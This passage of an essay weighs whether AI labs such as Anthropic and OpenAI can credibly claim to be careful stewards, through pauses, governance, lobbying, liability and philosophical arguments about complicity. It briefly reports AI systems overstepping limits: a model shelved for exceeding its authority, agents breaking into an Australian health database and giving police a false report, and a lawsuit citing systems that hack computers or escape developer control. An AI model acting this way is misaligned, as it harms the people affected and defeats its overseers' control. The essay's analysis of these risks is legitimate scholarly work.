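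OpenAI also dropped a planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Dropping a launch is a bigger sacrifice than a short pause, and OpenAI is the lab that Anthropic's founders left in distrust. But a lab that has more accidents has more occasions to stop, so pauses are a poor measure of how careful a lab is.

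In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. OpenAI then paused on its own several times in response to accidents. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was level or nearly level with Anthropic's best model. OpenAI evidently kept its place at the frontier despite a pause of several weeks, but it might have lost that place in a pause of years, which Karnofsky feared the old policy would require.

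Restricted releases may be a better example of Anthropic's influence. In April 2026 it gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI later limited access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon. But the US government also intervened, ordering Anthropic to suspend a successor, Fable 5, within days of its release in June. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Anthropic restricted access first, but its rivals may have been responding to the government as well as to its example.

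### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is a test of what happens when a careful firm turns work down. After Anthropic refused in February 2026 to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the department cut its use of the model and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

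The refusal therefore did little to keep advanced AI out of the military's hands. Whether it prevented the two uses Anthropic objected to depends on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said its agreement left broad room for military uses, including surveillance of US citizens. If the critics are right, a looser supplier displaced a stricter one.

The legal consequences for Anthropic are still unsettled. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar it from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026), but other parts of the federal government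 can still use it (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

The appeals judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They ruled that the designation depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and the company had admitted building restrictions into Claude. This makes it riskier for other AI companies to copy those restrictions. A race to the top needs customers who reward careful suppliers, but in this case one of the world's largest customers penalized Anthropic.

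Ordinary users rewarded Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal, and three months later investors valued the company at two and a half times its February level. The refusal was still a costly signal when Anthropic made it, because the company could not have counted on either result. It looks less costly in hindsight, and Anthropic's sales to businesses and consumers were already growing so fast that it could survive without the Pentagon. A smaller lab that depended on military contracts would have found the same decision much harder.

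Anthropic's limits also allowed a good deal of military use. It was one of several labs that dropped their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. The index's reviewers criticized it over a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When reporters asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude. He said the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines in any case, because a person had made the final decision.

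## What would make an AI lab's stewardship claim credible?

Anthropic gave up Pentagon work rather than drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Outsiders still can't tell from this how the company would behave if restraint threatened its place among the leading labs. Only a sufficiently costly signal can separate a sincere lab from a pretender.

### Why a pause is better evidence than a paper

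Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 10 to any lab, because it attracts staff and customers and makes regulators friendlier. Pausing work on a new model costs 12 in lost sales. A sincere lab also cares about the harm that the pause averts, and values that at 5. A pretender doesn't care about it at all. If outsiders reward either action with their trust, the labs' gains are:

| Lab | Pauses (cost 12) | Publishes a safety paper (cost 0.1) |
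|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |
| Pretender | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |

Outsiders who see a lab pause can reasonably trust it, because only a lab that is sincere about stewardship gains by pausing. Publishing research, however useful, gives them no reason to trust a lab more, because sincere and insincere labs both gain by it.

A pause distinguishes the sincere lab from the pretender only if it costs more than the reputation is worth (10) but less than the reputation and the averted harm together (15). Rivals can push the cost above that range. If they permanently win customers worth 4 during the pause, the cost rises to 16, and the sincere lab loses 1 by pausing. Rivals may also go ahead with the dangerous work, so that the pause averts less harm. If the sincere lab then values the averted harm at only 2, pausing at a cost of 16 loses it 4. It will carry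 on just as the pretender does, so outsiders can't treat its refusal to pause as proof of bad faith.

A pause can also cost too little to distinguish a sincere lab from a pretender. After a serious accident, a lab that carried on as usual might lose 7 in customers and legal trouble. Pausing would then cost only 5 more than carrying on, so a pretender would pause too.

To judge a stewardship claim, outsiders need to know what a lab gave up by taking an action, which they can only estimate. No single action will settle whether the claim is credible, so it helps to look for several kinds of evidence that would be hard to fake together.

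### Seven conditions from older industries

The older industries suggest seven conditions, each drawn from a case in which a firm's promise held or failed for a reason outsiders could have checked.

| Condition | Industrial case behind it | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint that cost something | BP's early emission cuts paid for themselves, so they proved little | Refused Pentagon terms, but won't slow down alone | Paused training after accidents and shelved a model |
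| Stopping rules fixed in advance and judged by outsiders | DuPont decided for itself what counted as "reputable evidence" | The company judges | The chief executive decides, but a non-profit committee can halt a release |
| Outside inspection with sanctions | Nuclear operators' grades reached their peers and their insurer | Voluntary evaluators | Voluntary evaluators |
| Support for laws that bind the firm itself | DuPont backed a treaty that covered both itself and its rivals | Backed a mild state law, with a mixed record on stricter ones | Opposed California's stricter bill and preferred federal rules |
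| Liability for harm | Reactor owners with capped liability bought pumps but no filters | Says obeying AI laws should not block lawsuits | Faces the same small state penalties |
| Results measured against the prior trend | PMI set a target that its existing decline would have met | Too little data | Too little data |
| Governance that withstands investors | BP dropped its output pledge while its shares lagged | Strong against investors, weak against founders | Foundation controls the board, but many directors sit on both |

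A sincere lab could fail some of these tests for good reasons. For instance, it can't make a government pass a law, though it can avoid weakening one.

### Restraint and the rules for stopping

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before listing its shares, is less encouraging than its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning building AI that improves its own successors. In terms of the signalling example, Anthropic is describing itself as a lab that would lose more than 15 by pausing alone.

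The main obstacle to a short pause is the prospect of falling behind competitors, not money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to cover several months of lost sales, although it has promised its suppliers far more than that over the coming years.

Defenders can point to the warnings in the same prospectus. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic cautions that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when doing so hurts shareholders in the near term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company extends the warning to "short, medium or long-term financial interests". A company gives up nothing by printing such warnings, but they make later restraint easier, because shareholders who bought after reading them would struggle to argue that the company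 had misled them.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than its pauses, because internal tests prompted it and not an accident.

A stopping rule that outsiders could rely on would name a test, a score that triggers the stop, and someone outside the company to judge the result. It would also settle in advance whether work stops or continues when the evidence is inconclusive, as Anthropic's was for months on chemical and biological weapons. That choice determines whether the lab has to prove its model safe to continue or critics have to prove it dangerous to stop the work.

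No lab has a rule like this. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, and its executives judge whether the narrower conditions for a delay apply. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release. But Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) reports that a committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted this in a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The committee isn't required to stop any release, but its power to do so means that the executives who want to sell the model don't have the final say.

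### Inspectors inside the labs

Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's prospectus still includes the company's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access, though the company could have quietly dropped it. The promise alone doesn't distinguish a sincere lab from an insincere one, since OpenAI matched it within days and gave up little by doing so. The terms of access matter more, because an evaluator who could lose access at any time has a reason to soften criticism. By Mowshowitz's account, the labs have so far withheld part of the access they promised.

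To keep inspectors from softening their criticism, INPO, the nuclear operators' own inspection body, kept its findings private but let peers and insurers learn the grades. An AI lab could similarly have evaluators keep its technical secrets confidential but let them publish, without its approval, whether it had kept each promise. Outsiders could also ask how long before a release the evaluators get the model, and whether the lab can dismiss them. A lab that was only pretending to be responsible would find these terms much harder to accept than a promise to admit evaluators.

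Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so signing it does little to distinguish one lab from another. The accord relies on its members' goodwill, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program does. Audits under the accord could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings and labs face consequences for failing.

Some people propose a body like INPO for AI labs. One precondition may already exist, because an accident at one lab could lead governments to restrict all of them. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed the labs' leaders in somewhat the way Three Mile Island alarmed the utilities.

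The other conditions are harder to meet because AI labs, unlike the utilities, compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret. If labs lent engineers to inspect one another, as utilities do through INPO, those engineers might take the secrets back to their employers. Independent evaluators could inspect the labs instead, but they would know less than a rival's engineers about how such systems go wrong.

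An AI version would also need a sanction. Labs could copy the utilities' mutual insurer, but each lab's premium would have to depend on its inspection grade. If three labs shared all losses equally, a lab that halved its own risk would get only a third of the savings.

### What the labs ask lawmakers for

A lab that would lose too much by stopping alone can still support a law that makes every lab stop. Suppose each lab would lose 12 under such a law, but the law would avert harm that a sincere lab values at 20 because it also restrains rivals. The sincere lab wants the law to pass even if nobody notices its support. A pretender wants credit for supporting the law but would rather it failed. If a public endorsement raises the law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, the pretender takes an expected loss of 0.6 and may gain a reputation worth 10. It therefore has good reason to endorse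 the law in public and weaken it in private, so outsiders learn more from draft bills and private letters than from endorsements.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before harm occurred. After lawmakers accepted many of these changes, Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

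Critics think Anthropic weakened the bill, and they make a similar complaint about its lobbying on New York's RAISE Act. Defenders can answer that Anthropic gave the bill qualified support, even though it was stricter than SB 53, which Anthropic later endorsed, while its main rival, OpenAI, opposed it outright. Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic did better than OpenAI on this bill but worse than DuPont did on the Montreal Protocol, which set binding cuts on DuPont's own products.

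SB 53 costs a large lab very little. At its rate of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million, the maximum penalty, about every 16 minutes. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill left the states much less room than Amodei called for in November, so the next version of the bill will be better evidence than either the draft or his statement.

Amodei's view that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits is one of the more persuasive positions Anthropic has taken, because it would expose Anthropic to larger claims. But lawsuits can recover only what a company can pay. If a swarm of AI agents did $400 billion of damage, a scale Amodei fears, Anthropic's cash would cover about a third, and its shares might be worth little after such an accident. Compulsory insurance would help with damage on that scale, but not with a catastrophe that left few people able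 to sue.

### Results that outsiders could compare

Philip Morris International measured its progress by customers, revenue and investment while its cigarette shipments fell no faster than before. An AI lab can make the same mistake by counting safety papers or finished projects. The two roadmap goals Anthropic had met by April 2026 were of this kind.

Better measures would show how often a lab's models do something dangerous, using the same test before and after a policy change. A count of break-ins by a lab's agents means little without the number of tests. Suppose a lab reports eight break-ins one year and four the next. If it ran 10,000 tests in the first year and 2,000 in the second, the rate rose from 0.08 to 0.2 percent even though the count halved.

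Even a falling rate of misbehavior may not be due to the lab's own efforts. If all labs' models improved equally because customers wanted reliable software, a careful lab would deserve no special credit. Repeating Gray Swan's tests on each new generation of models would show whether a lab was improving faster than it had before and faster than its rivals. The lab would also have to publish how quickly its models' capabilities were growing, because a model that misbehaves half as often per task but does ten times as much work may cause more harm in total.

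### Who can overrule Anthropic?

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its prospectus for a Nasdaq listing, and it went public on 19 November. A Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL, gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors in a company that large could put far more pressure on it than Elliott put on BP, so its shareholder voting rules matter.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This allows them to put safety first but doesn't require it. Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

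The trust elects four of the seven directors. Older accounts give other numbers because its power grew in stages. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes a "gradually increasing number" of seats. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes. The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the board's authorized seats, so if the trustees left one of their four seats empty, their appointees would only equal the other three directors in number.

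The founders decide who fills the other three seats. Through Founder LLC, the seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use that share, and holders of ordinary shares have the remaining 49.9 percent. Selling more shares to the public doesn't dilute the founders' majority.

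This protection has a gap. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that if a majority of the founders can't agree, the votes of their special share generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. If one founder left and the other six split three to three over what the mission required, public investors would in effect decide the question.

**Can the trust stop a dangerous release?** The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can't dismiss Amodei themselves, but they can choose directors who might. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If executives wanted to release one within days, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they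 chose, or replace them, before it went on sale.

Others may also be able to overrule the trust. Under the 2023 terms, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article calls a kind of failsafe. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that such terms could leave the trust with no real power. In June, Fortune (2026) still described investors as having the power to end it. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker adds that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

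So the listing made it harder for investors to control Anthropic. It also left the trust least able to restrain the people it would most need to restrain, the founders. Defenders see an advantage in this, because the founders started the company out of concern for safety and have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. No hedge fund can do to Anthropic what Elliott tried to do to BP. According to a paper that Fortune describes, Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's but doesn't solve the underlying conflict.

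Critics answer that investors were never the only source of pressure. The founders run a company that says it must achieve self-improving AI or lose, and each of them held more than 240 million shares in September. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic indefinitely. He thinks the trust will take over once enough of them leave, but that it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. They may all be excellent directors, but none is known as an expert on how AI systems fail. Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

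In a memo to staff about seeking investment from Gulf states, Amodei acknowledged that the prospect of future funding could give investors "soft power" and make them harder to resist. His answer was to take what Anthropic could get without conditions and "hold firm if they ask". The founders' votes now give this promise some legal backing, at least against shareholders. But votes don't protect Anthropic from a cloud provider, a large customer or a government, and the memo shows that he expected pressure to come from the need for money, not from a formal vote.

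### OpenAI's foundation and Google's executives

OpenAI's non-profit board used its power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had caused the dismissal. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it couldn't keep the company running without the employees who were ready to leave.

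After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors asked whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it couldn't. This should reassure investors more than the public. If he meant that no board could suddenly remove Anthropic's chief executive, it is also harder for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to act in an emergency.

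In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds a 26 percent stake. Under the agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, compared with the four of seven that Anthropic's trust controls. This authority and the committee's power to halt a release give OpenAI the stronger safeguards on paper.

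The weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly dealt with this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote. Fortune reports a concern that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure threatened the price of its own listing. Outsiders would learn more from such a request than from the agreement itself.

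The evidence on Google DeepMind is thinner. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, so it could afford a pause more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI, which would make a pause weaker evidence of sincerity. It also has no trust or foundation between its researchers and Google's shareholders, and no clear body that could halt a release. Its executives may well be careful, but outsiders who want to check must rely mostly on tests of models Google has already released.

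## If the claim is true, may the firm still impose the risk?

Suppose outsiders thoroughly checked a lab's record and found that its presence made AI less dangerous overall. The lab would still be exposing people to a danger it created, and some of them might say it had no right to, however much worse its rivals were. Philosophers have discussed this problem since the 1970s, often through stories about one person deciding whether to take a job.

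### The chemist and his keener rival

The best-known story is in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

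Utilitarians, who judge an act by its results for everyone, conclude that George should take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. He would do good by taking the place of another candidate, without having to persuade anyone else to change.

The argument is stronger when the stakes are higher. If a careful lab lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 80 million of the world's eight billion people. Founders who stayed out to keep a clear conscience would be putting it ahead of those lives.

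Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, took this reasoning seriously but thought people used it too freely. Refusing can have effects beyond the job itself, such as encouraging others to refuse. People also treat small harms as nothing. In Glover's example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. On the second, each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice one missing bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover would charge each bandit with a fraction of the harm, even when it is too small to notice.

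AI labs can make the same mistake with time that the bandits made. If five labs each bring dangerous AI forward by ten weeks, each can say that ten weeks hardly matter, but together they take almost a year from everyone who is trying to prepare. Someone who accepts Glover's corrections can still agree with the older chemist if the total favors taking part.

### Does taking part make the firm an author of the harm?

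Williams rejected the utilitarian answer in George's case. He objected that it makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own actions. It also requires George to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful, which Williams saw as an attack on George's integrity.

This defends George's right to refuse, but it doesn't show that a willing person would be wrong to accept. The founders of a safety-focused lab are willing, so the lab's critics also need to argue that people who take part share the blame for the harm.

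Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for humanitarian organizations, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin developed an account of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much the contribution matters to it, and what the contributor knows and intends. They also hold that complicity is always a reason against acting, but that the good it does can outweigh that reason.

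One of their cases is the refugee camps that formed after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Many of the killers controlled the camps and used the aid to strengthen their hold. The French section of Doctors Without Borders withdrew in late 1994, while other sections stayed into 1995 to treat the sick. Both choices had serious moral drawbacks, and it would be harsh to blame the doctors who stayed as if they had committed the killers' crimes.

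Defenders of a careful lab can compare it to prison doctors and factory inspectors, who work inside harmful systems and whom we don't usually want to leave if they are conscientious. But a prison doctor doesn't run the prison. The equivalent at an AI lab is a visiting evaluator, or perhaps a safety researcher, while the company itself trains and sells the model. A careful lab that replaces a riskier one lowers the total danger, but it alone creates the danger from its own systems. If one of those systems caused a disaster, the lab would have done the harm itself, rather than merely being complicit in it.

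According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), California law similarly doesn't let a developer defend itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

Causing a harm doesn't settle whether the act was wrong, though. A surgeon may offer an operation that kills 1 patient in 100 to people whose disease would kill 2 in 100. If a patient dies during the operation, the surgeon caused the death but was still right to operate. The operation is acceptable partly because it improves the patient's odds and partly because the patient agreed to it.

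The lab's defenders also say that refusing can be self-regarding, because the person who refuses keeps a clear conscience while others suffer the consequences. This is sometimes fair, but Williams answered in a later essay that it depends on what the person is thinking about. If George refuses because he cares about looking virtuous, the criticism is right. If he refuses because he can't bring himself to help make nerve gas, he is thinking about the gas and its victims. People who accept can be self-regarding too. A founder who is sure that only his own team can be trusted may be thinking mostly about himself.

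### The people at risk never agreed

No lab asked the world's population whether it would accept the risk. The consent objection is more reasonable if it asks for the sort of public permission that drivers have, rather than each person's agreement. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and a rule that required everyone's consent would forbid driving. But drivers need licenses and insurance under laws that pedestrians can vote to change, and most pedestrians benefit from the roads.

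David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, warned in October that the risks from AI are "much larger, for example, than a single nuclear power station melting down", according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. American labs can train a model without a government license, though a utility needs one before it can start a reactor.

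The careful firm has a better reply. If it lowers the risk to every person, each of them would choose the industry with the firm over the industry without it, and nobody could complain that the firm had made them worse off.

The choice between a responsible firm and a less responsible one leaves out the option many people would prefer, which is that no firm imposes the risk. Suppose a landlord is going to let one of his two nephews store fireworks in the basement. The tenants would prefer the careful nephew, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to the fireworks. The careful nephew can't keep fireworks out of the basement himself, but a court or a legislature might be able to, so he should at least not obstruct the tenants when they go to one.

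### Nonprofits ask a court to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable Education Fund, told Common Dreams that development should stop until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future".

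A 2023 class action against OpenAI had already made a similar complaint. It accused the industry of putting society aboard a plane that many experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of crashing, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. The plaintiffs wanted an independent council to approve uses of the company's products.

The new suit asks for much more. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, reports that the plaintiffs want to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on the day they sued. They also want to stop AI systems from directing research on more capable AI.

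They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
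- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The advocacy groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health or property of the public. To show that the companies have harmed them, the groups claim they had to divert resources from other planned work (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face as part of its evidence. It also cites agents that got into an Australian government health database and gave Philadelphia police a false report.

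The rest comes largely from the companies' own leaders. Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The plaintiffs also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will probably lead to the end of the world. That remark is weaker evidence, because he may not have meant it seriously. A Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI in 2025 also used it, but his or her essay, reproduced in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, conceded that Altman was "probably joking".

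The plaintiffs object that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. This is historically wrong, since cigarette makers have long justified selling a deadly product by saying that someone else would. But the principle is stronger, because courts don't usually excuse a polluter on the ground that another would have polluted the same river.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies didn't immediately respond. On 13 November Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled. The journalist Moran still counted the suit among Anthropic's troubles when its shares began trading on 19 November.

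The companies' replies to similar suits suggest what they might argue. In the Hawaii case, OpenAI said that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. After the request was filed, an OpenAI spokesman said that the company had paused training its most capable models and wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

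The new suit avoids the complaint about being singled out, at least among the five companies it names, but it faces other difficulties. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of loss of control credible but the extinction claims speculative, and points out that incomplete understanding doesn't mean having no control. Engineers can't fully predict how aircraft will behave either, and they manage the risk by testing and monitoring. Proving that AI is dangerous also doesn't prove that an unfair-competition law lets one state judge halt a whole field of technology.

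An order against five companies wouldn't bind Chinese labs, or American ones the plaintiffs left out. But it would remove the main rivals each lab cites as its reason for hurrying. It would also leave the labs free to study their existing models, as Amodei wants. A lab that is in the race only because the others are would have some reason to welcome a narrower version of the order.

Labs that slow down together without a government order face legal trouble. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit accusing the four companies of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A firm that wants a common limit therefore has a practical as well as a moral reason to ask the government to impose it.

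### Stewards who choose themselves

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic suggests in its prospectus that it is well placed to handle AI's risks because it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company". Nobody outside the company gave it that job. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to the idea that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a few to control, calling an "extreme concentration of power" inherently problematic. He would instead spread the technology widely, but Meta would also be deciding this for everyone else.

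Self-appointment isn't always wrong. A passer-by may jump into a lake to save a swimmer, but she acts in an emergency, hands over when the ambulance arrives, and gains no lasting authority. Inspectors and doctors, the lab's other role models, answer to someone who can dismiss them or take away their licenses. Anthropic's founders can overrule its safety trust with the help of employees, so they answer mostly to themselves.

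The objection that a steward appointed itself doesn't mean the firm's presence is harmful, since the firm may be right about both the danger and its own competence. But good results don't give it a permanent right to the role. The longer the emergency lasts, the less excuse the firm has for not having found someone else to answer to.

The firm's owners and staff also profit from the conclusion that it should exist. George gets a salary and relief for his family. According to Moran, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, and its value reached about $2 trillion on the first day. Each co-founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and would be worth about $4 billion after their pledged donations.

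A financial stake doesn't make a lab's reasoning wrong, and its critics have careers and reputations at stake too, though rarely on that scale. But the estimates behind stewardship claims are full of guesses, and people with billions at stake will tend to guess in their own favor. If a lab believes it lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point when it actually raises it by one, the 80 million expected lives saved become 80 million expected lives lost. Judges step aside from cases involving companies whose shares they own, even if they would have ruled correctly. A firm can't step aside from deciding whether to exist, but it can let people who own no shares in it check its estimate.

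Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step toward reducing AI's risks. This may be sincere, but it treats the mission and the money as if they always favored the same decision. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the aim was to make the industry better "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing". Outsiders will learn whether he means it when the mission and the money conflict.

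### What a permitted steward would owe

Despite these objections, a firm may still take part in the industry if its presence really lowers the danger. But the objections show that this permission is conditional and comes with duties to the people the firm puts at risk.

The firm would owe disclosure to the people it puts at risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. But the law requires those pages for the benefit of investors, who can sell their shares if the risks worry them. Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calls for a second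 prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

The most useful thing such a document could contain is the estimate behind the stewardship claim: how much risk the firm thinks it adds through its own systems and by speeding up its rivals, how much it thinks it removes, and its evidence for both. The numbers would be rough, and critics would attack them, but a firm that asks others to accept a risk because total risk is lower as a result should be willing to publish its estimate.

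Compensation is harder, because the worst outcomes leave nobody to pay. Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. For smaller harms, such as break-ins by a lab's agents, a steward could pay victims promptly without making them prove negligence. For catastrophic harms, it could only pay in advance, as the operator of a waste site makes yearly payments to the town that hosts it. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying AI's economic and social effects with governments. The research may be valuable, but the sum is less than two days of the company's revenue this year. It also doesn't go to the people who carry the risk.

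A steward should also support public control, including rules that would make it lose its lead. JB Branch of Public Citizen accuses the labs of fighting regulation "tooth and nail" and then crying for help when the dangers arrive. The charge is unfair to Anthropic, which backed California's SB 53, but more accurate about OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047. OpenAI has argued in court that elected politicians rather than judges should decide how to regulate AI. That is a reasonable position, and it means OpenAI owes the politicians honest help when they try. They may try soon, because Democrats won control of Congress in November and, according to Swenson, are stressing the need for regulation.

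The firm's last duty is to be ready to leave. Its permission to impose the risk depends on facts that can change, such as who would replace it, how much it speeds up its competitors, and whether its safety work still finds anything. If George learned that the keener chemist had taken a post elsewhere, and that the laboratory would close if he left, he would lose his reason to stay.

Leaving badly could also do harm. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, rivals would probably offer its researchers jobs, and Musk's company could use the computing power it now rents to Anthropic. To leave carefully, the firm might stop training larger models, keep its safety researchers together and publish what they know. The French doctors who left the Rwandan camps explained publicly why they were going, which put pressure on governments to act. A leading lab that did the same would be hard to ignore, so the duty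 to leave matters most while the firm still has a lead.
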